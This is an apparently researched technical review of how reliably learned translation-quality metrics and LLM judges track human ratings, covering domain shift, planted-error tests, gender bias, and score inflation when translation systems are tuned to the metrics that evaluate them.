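With the first thousand judgements, the metric gets about one more pair right in every hundred. The paper calls this improvement dramatic, but it is modest, though noise in the ratings limits how high any metric could score. Those judgements brought more than 60% of the total gain. Professional translators took 54 to 78 seconds to rate each Japanese passage. At that pace, a thousand ratings would take 15 to 22 hours, which a hospital could manage.

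The training and test judgements came from the same systems and the same pool of linguists, so part of the gain may come from learning those linguists' habits, or which kinds of passage they tend to mark down. A hospital whose own nurses supply the ratings would want the metric to learn their habits. But what the metric learned about this year's two systems would be less useful if the hospital replaces them next year.

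Further training of the underlying encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, on medical and scientific text without ratings improved BERTScore but not COMET. By contrast, metrics with additional encoder training did better on African languages in WMT's 2024 task. One possible reason for the difference is that XLM-RoBERTa already handled English, German, Russian and Chinese well, and COMET instead lacked information about how raters judge biomedical texts.

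Training on WMT's ratings also helped COMET on the biomedical texts. Before any training on ratings, its correlation was 0.118 on WMT and 0.071 on the biomedical texts. One pass through the direct assessments raised these to 0.324 and 0.282, an almost identical gain. Further passes added little on either and caused no sudden drop on the biomedical texts. In-domain ratings are therefore better seen as a supplement to WMT's large public collection than as a replacement for it.

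Results on other material support the same conclusion. Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on WebNLG, a task in which systems write short descriptions from database entries, with 4,677 rated outputs. Without the Wikipedia stage or WMT's ratings, BLEURT needed about a third of the WebNLG ratings to beat the usual metrics on most measures. With the Wikipedia stage, it was competitive after training on 836 ratings. With WMT's ratings as well, it roughly matched BERTScore before training on any WebNLG ratings. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports that the 2022 version of COMET, fine-tuned on the developers' own direct assessments, agreed with human raters on their internal texts better than the public version did.

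### The same systems and raters on three kinds of text

Schmidt and colleagues tried to separate the effect of subject matter from the effects of systems and raters. Six translation systems, including GPT-4o, DeepL, Microsoft's Azure translator and the open model X-ALMA, translated three kinds of English text into German, Korean and Chinese. The texts were news from WMT 2023, medical and regulatory text from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The log entries are short, often ungrammatical and full of abbreviations. For each language, the same small group of people rated all three kinds by error span annotation, with at least two people per passage. They produced 18,800 annotations in all.

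All five metrics worked without references. Three of them (xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi) were fine-tuned on human ratings, and the paper mostly reports the average of these three. The fourth, Remedy, was trained on which of two translations raters preferred. The fifth was GPT-4o, prompted as a judge.

The metrics seemed to have no problems scoring single passages. For English-to-Chinese translation, the fine-tuned metrics' accuracy was 0.60 on news and 0.62 on plant logs, and Remedy's was 0.62 on news and 0.69 on plant logs. For each language and kind of text, at least one metric's accuracy was within about 0.05 of the agreement between two human raters. On German news, Remedy agreed with a rater more often than a second rater did (0.58 against 0.55).

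But 0.55 is a low standard, so Schmidt and colleagues reduced the rater noise in two ways, both tested on the German translations.

The first method was to average several people's scores for the same passage. Four people had rated the news and the medical texts. Agreement between individual raters was 0.55 on news and 0.53 on the medical texts, and it rose to 0.66 and 0.63 when the average of two raters was compared with the average of the other two. The metrics' agreement with a single rater was 0.54 on news and 0.50 on the medical texts. Their agreement with the average of all four raters was 0.60 on news, but only 0.53 on the medical texts. Averaging made the human scores more consistent by about the same amount on both kinds of text, so more of the remaining disagreement on the medical texts must come from the metrics. Averaging four metrics' scores did not meaningfully improve agreement,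 which suggests that the metrics share many errors.

The plant logs had only two raters per passage, so the team turned to a cheaper method. They averaged each system's scores over a group of n passages and compared the groups. Suppose system A is better than system B by d points on average, and the difference on single passages varies with a standard deviation of s. If the differences are independent and roughly normal, a group of n passages puts A ahead with probability

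Φ(√n × d / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2 and s = 10, this is 58% for one passage, 84% for 25 and 98% for 100. Now take a metric that favours system B by 2 points on average, with the same spread. It puts A ahead 42% of the time for one passage, 16% for 25 and 2% for 100. On single passages, the rater and the biased metric look almost equally erratic. Grouping makes the rater nearly always right and the metric nearly always wrong.

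With single passages from the plant logs, the best metric was about 0.04 below the agreement between the raters. As the groups of log passages grew, human agreement approached 1.0 and the metrics levelled off near 0.8, leaving a gap of about 0.20. On news, the metrics stayed close to the raters at every group size. Grouping also showed that the GPT-4o judge made some use of the source text. On single passages it did no better than a sentinel that receives only the translation, but with six or more passages per group it was ahead by about 0.08 on all three kinds of text.

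A test with large groups, though, shows only whether a metric ranks the systems correctly. Averaging several raters' scores for each page is the more relevant test for a hospital deciding which pages to send to a nurse, and nobody has done that for the plant logs.

Comparing whole systems gives similar results in all three languages. On the plant logs, soft pairwise accuracy between raters was about 0.96 or higher. For the metrics, it was 0.78 to 0.83 according to the paper's abstract and 0.78 to 0.87 according to its main text. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so ranking one clear pair in the wrong order lowers the score by up to 0.067. The metrics' shortfall of 0.09 to 0.18 against the raters is equivalent to between one and three such mistakes.

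### Reversed rankings and pessimistic scores

The German results show some of those mistakes. The table gives the scores of three systems relative to the average system on each kind of text. Each of the two human columns gives the scores from a pair of raters for news and medical texts, and from a single rater for plant logs.

| Text | System | Humans A | Humans B | Fine-tuned metrics | GPT-4o judge |
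|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | DeepL | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.35 | 0.11 |
| | Azure | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| | X-ALMA | −1.13 | −1.40 | −0.71 | −1.66 |
| Medical | DeepL | 0.41 | 0.41 | −1.20 | 0.98 |
| | Azure | 0.76 | 1.41 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| | X-ALMA | −1.55 | −1.55 | 0.34 | −1.51 |
| Plant logs | DeepL | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| | Azure | 0.40 | 0.55 | −1.33 | −0.81 |
| | X-ALMA | −1.55 | −1.09 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

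On news, X-ALMA came last of the three systems in every human and automatic evaluation. On the medical texts, the fine-tuned metrics scored it higher than DeepL, while both pairs of raters favored DeepL. On the plant logs, the fine-tuned metrics and the GPT-4o judge scored it higher than Azure. The scores have been rescaled so that every column has a similar spread on each kind of text, so they show that the order changed, but the original difference between two systems may have been small.

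The reversal did not occur in Korean or Chinese. Schmidt and colleagues speculate that X-ALMA and the metrics may share more training data for German, which has more human ratings. They also mention that the German systems may have been closer in quality, which would make their order easier to change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A second fault did appear in all three languages. On the plant logs, the fine-tuned metrics scored translations 0.37 standard deviations lower than the raters did, with a gap of 0.30 to 0.45 in each language. The paper standardises each rater's and each metric's scores before comparing them, so the metrics' scores on the logs are low relative to their own scores on the other texts. The translation-only sentinel also scored the logs too low, in much the same way, so the cause may be the logs' clipped style, which a faithful translation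 preserves. Remedy scored the logs 0.30 to 0.48 too high and the medical texts too low. The GPT-4o judge mostly stayed within 0.15 of the raters. The paper therefore recommends language-model judges for comparing quality across subjects, although the judge's accuracy on single German and Korean passages was only 0.47 to 0.48.

The errors that xCOMET marks help explain its low scores. Precision is the share of the text it marked that a rater also marked, and recall is the share of the rater's marks that it found.

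| Text | xCOMET precision | xCOMET recall | Second rater's precision | Second rater's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Medical | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plant logs | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

xCOMET's recall of 0.80 is unimpressive because it marked so much text. Dividing recall by precision suggests that it marked very roughly 3.5 times as much text as the raters did on the plant logs, and 1.7 times as much on news. In a translation of "Grease line is interrupted near the front end", the raters marked two words and xCOMET marked many. The paper also found that xCOMET's internal vectors cluster by subject more than by quality. This is consistent with xCOMET using the subject as a cue, but a model can represent the subject without the subject affecting the score.

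### How far the controlled experiment reaches

Translation quality differed between the texts even though the same systems translated all of them. The plant translations had an average human score of 65 out of 100, against 84 for news and 81 for the medical texts, and 58% of their errors were major, against 27% in news. The plant logs therefore combine domain shift with quality drift, in the opposite direction from the BLEURT experiment. The medical texts are a cleaner test of subject matter because their translation quality was close to that of news, and they are also the closest to a hospital's discharge instructions. Metric performance dropped less on them than on the plant logs. At the system level, the fine-tuned metrics and Remedy scored roughly 0.74 to 0.87 on the medical texts, compared with about 0.85 to 0.91 for metrics on news, while the GPT-4o judge remained at 0.85 to 0.91.

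The raters may also have made some of the same mistakes, especially about plant jargon. The German raters were students aged 20 to 25 who had experience of linguistic annotation and were told to look up unfamiliar abbreviations online. The Korean and Chinese raters were professional translators, so this is less of a concern for results that hold in all three languages.

The only language-model judge was a version of GPT-4o from December 2024, and one of the six systems it graded was GPT-4o itself. Newer judges may do better or worse. Other researchers can test them on the news and medical ratings, which are public, but not on the plant logs, where the gap was largest, because the logs belong to a company and the team cannot release them.

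## Tests with planted errors and malformed output

A hospital can learn something about a translation metric without asking nurses for ratings, by changing the dose in a correct translation and checking whether the score falls. The original is known to be better, and because only the dose differs, any change in the score must come from that edit. The same approach works for malformed output, such as an empty line or a translation in the wrong language.

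The tester chooses the errors, and real systems may rarely make them, so these tests can show that a metric has a weakness but not how often it matters. Passing them also doesn't guarantee that a metric measures quality well. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that BLEU passed all their translation tests, even though metrics built on language models agree better with human raters.

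### Malformed output and faulty set-ups in COMET

In their study of COMET's pitfalls, Zouhar and colleagues tested the 2022 version on several kinds of worthless output. An empty translation should score 0 because it conveys nothing.

| English-to-German output | Average COMET score |
|---|---|
| A real system's translations | 0.837 |
| Fluent German sentences from another test | 0.373 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 |
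| The unrelated sentences with their words shuffled | 0.244 |

COMET's training data probably included no empty translations rated 0, and its score for an empty translation varies with the source sentence. The reference-free metric CometKiwi scored 8 of a real system's 550 German-to-English translations lower than an empty translation.

Suppose the real system returned nothing for one sentence in twenty. Its average score would fall from 0.837 to about 0.812. If empty lines scored 0, it would fall to 0.795. The difference of 0.017 is about as large as the gap in COMET scores that WMT's organisers found meaningful between two systems.

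Output in the wrong language is harder to notice in the scores. Correct Russian translations averaged 0.853. Replacing them with Ukrainian translations of the same English sentences lowered the average to 0.797, still far above the 0.463 for random Russian sentences. Chinese translations scored 0.536. COMET has no input that specifies the desired language, and its encoder tends to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language. A system that produced Ukrainian for one sentence in ten would lower its average by only about 0.006.

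The retraining experiment described earlier gave much the same result for German as for Chinese. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German examples raised the average score for German from 0.770 to 0.790. The effect can also spread between languages, since the German average rose to 0.783 when the lowest-rated quarter of the Chinese examples was removed instead.

A metric can also fail because of how it is run, whatever the texts. People sometimes run neural networks with less precise numbers to save memory and time. Sixteen-bit numbers gave practically the same COMET scores as the usual 32-bit ones and roughly halved the running time on a graphics card for German. Eight-bit numbers, which COMET doesn't support by default, ruined the metric. For English to German on an ordinary processor, pairwise accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.385, which is worse than guessing. The average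 score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, so a user who looked only at the scores would have thought the translations had improved.

Using an old version of the software also changed the scores, although the trained model was the same. People who still used Python 3.7 got version 1.1.2 of the COMET package, which scored one system's German translations at 0.796 and its Chinese ones at 0.911. Version 2.2.2 scored the same translations at 0.837 and 0.862. Since one score went up and the other down, no fixed correction can make old and new results comparable.

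Most of the remedies are cheap:

- Set the score of every empty translation to 0 before averaging.
- Run a language identifier and do the same for output in the wrong language.
- Calculate BLEU or chrF as well, because malformed output usually shares few words with the reference.
- Use 16-bit numbers on a graphics card and 32-bit numbers elsewhere.
- Report the COMET model, the software version and the precision.

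At least 50 of the 417 papers that Zouhar and colleagues checked did not say which COMET model they used. The team released a small program, sacreCOMET, that records these details. They have no ready fix for biases that COMET learns from its training data. They also have no ready way to combine several references, since averaging the scores, taking the highest score and using a more elaborate six-pass method each helped for some language pairs and hurt for others.

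### One error at a time

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested 14 metrics on subtler errors. They translated 1,000 sentences from ten languages into English with Google Translate and corrected the serious mistakes by hand. They then altered the translations in 35 ways, from a missing full stop to a wrong number, and checked that nothing else had changed. A metric was right if it scored the unaltered translation strictly higher than the altered one.

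| Metric | All alterations | Critical errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.7% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| chrF | 87.5% | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| COMET | 94.8% | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| BLEURT | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Prism | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| COMET, reference-free | 85.2% | 84.5% | 89.9% |

BLEU can miss an error entirely, because replacing one word that doesn't match the reference with another non-matching word leaves the score unchanged. Human ratings don't seem to be necessary for doing well on this test, since BERTScore and Prism were not fitted to any and matched BLEURT, which was. The reference-free COMET scored a completely unrelated sentence above the real translation about half the time, and a sentence without its final full stop above the complete one in 88% of cases.

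Getting the order right is a low bar, because the altered version may score only a hair lower. Karpinska and colleagues therefore compared each drop with the drop for an empty translation:

z = (score of original − score of altered version) / (score of original − score of empty translation)

For a wrong number, z ranged from 0.004 to 0.07 across the learned metrics. For a word repeated four times, which hardly misleads anyone, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.72. BERTScore's z was 0.33 when the sentence was all in lower case and 0.044 when a number was wrong. z is a rough measure because it depends on how each metric scores an empty text, but that can't explain why BERTScore penalises lower case more than a wrong number. Karpinska and colleagues also cite a 2022 case study by Amrhein and Sennrich, which found that COMET was not sensitive to errors in numbers and names.

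He et al. increased the damage step by step and expected the score to fall each time. Cutting off the end of a text made the most metrics fail, including some versions of BERTScore, COMET and Prism. When they shortened summaries, BERTScore's precision rose enough to cancel out the loss of recall, because the beginnings of summaries resembled the references more than the endings did. Every metric passed on WMT's short translations, where the undamaged versions differed from the references by only a few words, so any loss was easy to detect. UniEval, which scores summaries by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, failed another test. It gave 0.905 to a "summary" that said only that it was coherent, consistent and relevant, while real summaries averaged 0.864.

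Other test sets cover particular languages in more depth. The German research centre DFKI built one for German and English with 19,347 examples of more than 100 linguistic phenomena, and added English to Russian in 2023. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) cites DFKI's 2023 results as evidence that metrics perform poorly on the passive voice. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to rewrite texts at six levels of damage to test metrics such as COMET and BLEURT. This saves labour, but the quality of the test depends on how well the model produces the requested level of damage.

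### A wrong dose

Suppose the reference translation of an instruction is "Take 5 mg twice a day with food", and two systems produce these versions:

| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Take 5 mg twice daily with food | 0.42 |
| Take 50 mg twice a day with food | 0.71 |

The first is correct and the second could poison the patient, yet BLEU scores the second much higher because it shares three of the reference's five four-word sequences, while the first shares only one. BLEU counts "50" as one more unmatched word.

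A learned metric would probably treat "twice daily" and "twice a day" as equivalent and give the first translation a high score. But it might also wrongly treat "5 mg" and "50 mg" as nearly the same. The two expressions occur in similar contexts, so training an encoder to fill in missing words may give them similar vectors. The human ratings may do little to correct this, because translations that are perfect except for a wrong number are probably rare in the training data.

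The DEMETR ratios allow a rough estimate of the penalty. COMET's English-to-German scores were about 0.50 lower for an empty translation than for a real one. If a wrong number lowers the score by 0.4% to 7% of that difference, the overdose lowers it by 0.002 to 0.035. Choosing a different correct wording could easily change the score by as much. In a file of 1,000 instructions, a single wrong dose would have no noticeable effect on the average.

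Whether a learned metric ranks a correct translation above an incorrect one depends on how the two are worded. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested this with errors in numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the two translations differ only in the error, as in "Take 5 mg twice daily" and "Take 50 mg twice daily". At the second, the incorrect translation is the reference with an error inserted, and the correct one is worded slightly differently from the reference. At the third, the correct one is worded very differently. Correlations fell much more steeply from level to level for metrics that use a reference than for reference-free metrics. An earlier WMT test used only the easiest kind of comparison and found few problems with numbers.

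The ACES team found the same weakness with translations that keep nearly all the reference's words but change the meaning, for example by swapping Oslo and Zurich in a list of dates and places. Learned metrics that use a reference gave the correct translation the higher score in just over half the cases, and reference-free metrics did so in just over 60%. A reference helps a metric identify a good translation, but it also raises the score of a bad one that is worded similarly.

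### What newer metrics have fixed

The ACES challenge set contains 36,476 examples of 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 47 metrics from WMT 2022 and 2023. The table shows some of the paper's correlations, converted into the share of pairs of translations in which a metric scored the better one higher. The first column covers nonsense words and wrong numbers, names, dates and units.

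| Metric | Numbers, names etc. | Omission | Addition | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% | 71% | 87% | 83% |
| COMET (2020 version) | 51% | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| COMET (2022 version) | 56% | 91% | 65% | 54% |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 73% | 96% | 77% | 35% |
| xCOMET (2023 ensemble) | 78% | 89% | 66% | 29% |
| MetricX (2023 version) | 83% | 78% | 49% | 26% |

Metrics clearly improved on numbers and names, but not everyone who runs COMET benefits. The COMET entry at WMT 2022, an ensemble, got 73% of these pairs right. The 2022 version that ran as a baseline a year later got 56%, and it was probably the single model that the public can download.

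Metrics still often fail to detect additions, although they have always detected omissions fairly well. To create additions, Amrhein and colleagues removed a phrase from both the source and the reference, then had the metric score two translations, one without the phrase and one that still contained it. MetricX did no better than chance. The type of rating in the training data may be part of the reason. In 2022, MetricX came in two sizes, each with one version trained only on direct assessments and another trained on MQM ratings as well. For the smaller size, adding MQM ratings raised accuracy on numbers and names from 75% to 84% but lowered it on additions from 70% to 36%. Accuracy changed in the same directions for the larger size.

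The results for wrong languages overstate the problem. The candidate in the wrong language was a professional translation into a similar language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, and its competitor was a machine translation that may have contained mistakes. A reference-free metric also has no input specifying which language the user wanted. Still, xCOMET and MetricX had a Spanish reference to compare with and usually scored the Catalan higher. A language identifier is a better tool for detecting output in the wrong language.

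Metrics designed to mark individual errors did not yet do so reliably. On a version of ACES with the exact location of each error labeled, xCOMET had an F1 score of 11%, and the best method tested reached 27%. Only exact matches counted, so a metric that marked one word too many got no credit for that error.

Developers can add artificial examples of such errors to the training data, as Google has done for later versions of MetricX. This should help most with errors that developers have anticipated, but not with the tokeniser problems described earlier.

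### Gender

ACES also includes sentences in which the source reveals a person's gender but the reference doesn't. A German sentence might say that the manager fired a female baker, while the English reference mentions only "the baker". The metric should then score a translation with "the female baker" above one with "the male baker". The 2020 version of COMET scored the correct translation higher in 79% to 89% of cases when the person was male, but in only 19% to 32% when the person was female. COMET's 2022 ensemble had the opposite bias, with 97% to 100% for women and 19% to 69% for men. Both metrics take the source as input but made little use of it. CometKiwi, which compares the translation only with the source, was right in 90% to 99% of cases.

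Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 reference-free metrics on translations from English into languages that mark gender, such as Italian. When the English sentence didn't specify a person's gender, most metrics scored the masculine translation higher than an equally valid feminine one. The differences were often tiny. For example, when Mistral 7B was prompted as a judge, the feminine translations averaged 99.6% of the masculine score. But a small, consistent difference matters when a company discards translations that score below a threshold, and the feminine translations fell below such thresholds more often.

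When the sentence itself made the gender clear, CometKiwi's 2022 version chose the wrong form in 11% of cases, with 1.7 times as many errors for women as for men. The largest 2023 version was wrong in 7% of cases, with slightly fewer errors for women. When only the preceding sentence revealed the gender, the 2022 version's error rate was 28% with that English sentence added to the input and 19% with a machine translation of it added as well. However, almost all the improvement was for men, leaving 6.7 times as many errors for women as for men. These metrics were not designed to read context, so the result is mainly a warning against adding context without checking its effect.

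### Machine-translated references

A reference translation can be faulty, or at least less independent than it should be. Some human translators start from machine output, and their translations tend to be more literal and closer to the output of other systems. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* by replacing the human references for WMT's 2021 news test with machine translations in which raters had found no errors. The references always came from a system other than those being compared.

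They also fine-tuned Prism on MQM ratings, so they could compare the same metric with and without training on human ratings. The table averages three language pairs.

| Metric | Passages, human references | Passages, machine references | Systems, human references | Systems, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.112 | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| chrF | 0.157 | 0.126 | 74.1% | 61.4% |
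| Prism | 0.218 | 0.208 | 77.0% | 64.0% |
| Prism, fine-tuned | 0.251 | 0.245 | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| COMET | 0.283 | 0.274 | 69.3% | 68.5% |

The figures for passages are Kendall correlations, and those for systems are pairwise accuracies. Fine-tuning barely changed how accurately Prism ranked systems with human references, but it raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points with machine references. A test with only good references would have missed this benefit. Vamvas and colleagues caution that pairwise accuracy varies a lot by chance, but the correlations for passages show the same tendency. Even the fine-tuned Prism lost 9 points with machine references, so training on ratings reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. This is a reason to distrust a high BLEU or chrF score more than a high COMET score on WMT's 2026 test, which uses corrected or synthetic references.

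## What happens when systems are tuned to a metric

Planted errors test only the weaknesses that a tester has thought of. A developer who tunes a translation system to a metric searches for weaknesses far more widely, usually without meaning to, because tuning favours anything that raises the score, including mistakes that the metric doesn't detect. Developers use metrics to choose among a system's candidate translations, to reward it during training, and to filter its training data. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is then used to evaluate the system.

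### Choosing among candidates

The simplest method is reranking. The system produces several translations of a passage, a reference-free metric such as CometKiwi scores each one, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one. As the best-of-100 example showed, the selected translation's score tends to be too high if the metric's errors are independent of quality.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding works with reference-based metrics, although no reference exists when a system is in use. It treats the candidates themselves as references and outputs the one with the highest average score against all of them:

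ĥ = argmax over h in C of (1/|C|) Σ u(h, r), summed over r in C

C is the set of candidates, and u(h, r) is the metric's score for candidate h with r as the reference. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, proposed using learned metrics such as BLEURT as u, instead of choosing the translation that the system considers most probable. Suppose a system offers three versions of a discharge instruction, and a metric gives them these invented scores:

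| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Take one tablet every morning | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| B: Take a tablet each morning | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| C: Take one tablet every evening | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Candidate A scores highest because it resembles both of the others. If the source says "evening", the patient gets the wrong instruction, because two of the three candidates share the mistake. The metric also contributes to the error because it barely distinguishes "morning" from "evening", so even the correct translation adds to A's score.

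Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 candidates per passage. MetricX predicted an average of 1.58 penalty points with greedy decoding, where the system always takes the most probable next word, and 0.66 after MBR decoding with MetricX. The drop was equivalent to almost one minor error per passage. But compared with human ratings, the neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations chosen with the same metric or with a different neural metric. Choosing with an ensemble of metrics reduced the overestimation, and raters scored the resulting translations higher than those chosen with a single metric.

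Pombal and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 candidates per passage from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 39.14 |

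Choosing translations with COMET raised COMET scores, while choosing them with BLEURT lowered COMET scores slightly. The reverse was true of BLEURT scores. In the other three language directions, MBR raised scores on all the neural metrics. BLEU fell by 4 to 5 points in those directions, but it penalises any rewording, so the drop alone doesn't mean the translations got worse.

The team then compared how COMET and chrF changed on individual passages. When they improved the system without using a metric, by replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, the two scores moved in the same direction on more than 70% of passages. With COMET-based MBR, the scores did so on about 63%, and on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. That is more than the 1.7 points that WMT's organisers had found to be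 a meaningful difference between two systems in 2025, so such thresholds can't be trusted for a system that uses the metric to choose its output.

Language-model judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained as a judge, chose among candidate Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but the average COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

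### Training with the metric as reward

Reranking can only pick from what a system already produces, whereas training changes what it produces. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, first trained ordinary translation models on human translations. They then continued with minimum risk training, which reduces the expected loss

R(θ) = Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) Δ(ŷ, y)

x is a source sentence, y its reference and ŷ one of 12 candidates that the model generates. P is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to that candidate, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. Training therefore moves probability toward high-scoring candidates. The team repeated the training for several metrics and six language directions.

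For English to German, Yan and colleagues trained a translation model against a later, multilingual version of BLEURT. The BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU dropped to zero and COMET's score turned negative. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same few lines of clumsy German praising a hotel's location and staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence about sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

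The training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made the model more likely to produce such sentences. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT fails to penalize them because of its own training data, but they didn't test this. Fitting a metric to human ratings can't be the only cause. BARTScore isn't fitted to ratings and instead uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, yet tuning a German-to-English model to it led the model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

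Training against COMET caused no such collapse. The COMET score rose by 13% and the BLEURT score by 2%, while the BLEU score fell by 15%. Nobody rated the translations, so they may have improved or merely acquired faults that COMET and BLEURT both miss. Training against BLEURT also worked normally for translation into English.

The team kept the version of the model that scored highest on the metric used in training, which is a poor way to detect a collapse. The English-to-German run tuned to BLEURT scored highest after 5,750 training steps, and the one tuned to COMET after 550. COMET also rose at first during the BLEURT run, so checking a second metric would have shown that training should stop sooner.

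Yan and colleagues found two ways to prevent the collapse. One was to keep the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the human translation word by word:

L = λ L_risk + (1 − λ) L_ordinary

Values of λ around 0.5 worked best. The other method was to train against BLEURT together with BERTScore or COMET. They measured the variety of the output by the entropy of the sentence frequencies. It was 6.58 bits after training against BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either pair of metrics it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for a test of 3,003 sentences, so the model was no longer repeating sentences.

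### Filtering the training data

Interference is milder when a metric only selects the training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by taking those that scored highest on one of three reference-free metrics. The table shows how the resulting models scored on English-to-Chinese translation. All the neural metrics in it are reference-free versions.

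| Data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

On each neural metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric. Yet every filtered model scored higher than the model trained on randomly selected data on all four metrics, including BLEU, which wasn't used for filtering. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that filtering helped, but they can't show which filter is best.

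### Held-out metrics and corrected scores

The usual precaution is to evaluate with a metric that was not used for tuning. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reranks only with CometKiwi and evaluates with BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words), Remedy, MetricX and xCOMET, all with reference translations. It also uses human ratings for English to Japanese. The human ratings are the most important check, because learned metrics trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

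Pombal and colleagues tested the precaution on WMT's 2024 translation task. A version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. For pairs of systems that included this one, COMET's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, which weren't used to choose the translations, scored 0.820 to 0.822, so switching to another neural metric would not have improved accuracy. chrF scored 0.596.

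The team's own remedy, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET's score would have been without interference. It uses a regression model, trained on translations that no metric has selected, to predict a passage's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. This prediction replaces COMET's actual score for the tuned system. If COMET's score has risen much more than expected from the other metrics' scores, the replacement removes most of the excess.

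According to the paper, the method ranks systems more accurately than existing metrics, but its average advantage over uncorrected COMET was 0.0001. Against the strongest rivals (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), accuracy rose from 0.678 to 0.685. With 32 such comparisons across the 11 language pairs, that gain is about a quarter of one comparison. The best of 18 variants reached 0.866, but the team compared the variants on the same data, so the method needs another test. A hospital whose supplier reranks with COMET would learn more by having its nurses rate a sample of translations than by using this method.

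### WMT's automatic and human rankings

In 2025 WMT published two rankings of the same systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) gave an automatic ranking, which for most language pairs averaged rescaled scores from MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two prompted judges. The paper warned that the results might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) later gave the human ranking.

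Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, showed the most conspicuous difference between its automatic and human rankings. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on xCOMET and a prompted judge. The organisers' automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and the same judging prompt with other language models. For 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, the automatic ranking used learned metrics and judges, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all 14. Human raters placed it first among the machine systems in only one of those pairs, English to Korean, and its median position was fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 11, including one tie. The table shows how much the gap varied for translation out of English.

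| Target language | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Best machine system's human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's position among machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 2nd |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2nd |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4th |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 13th |

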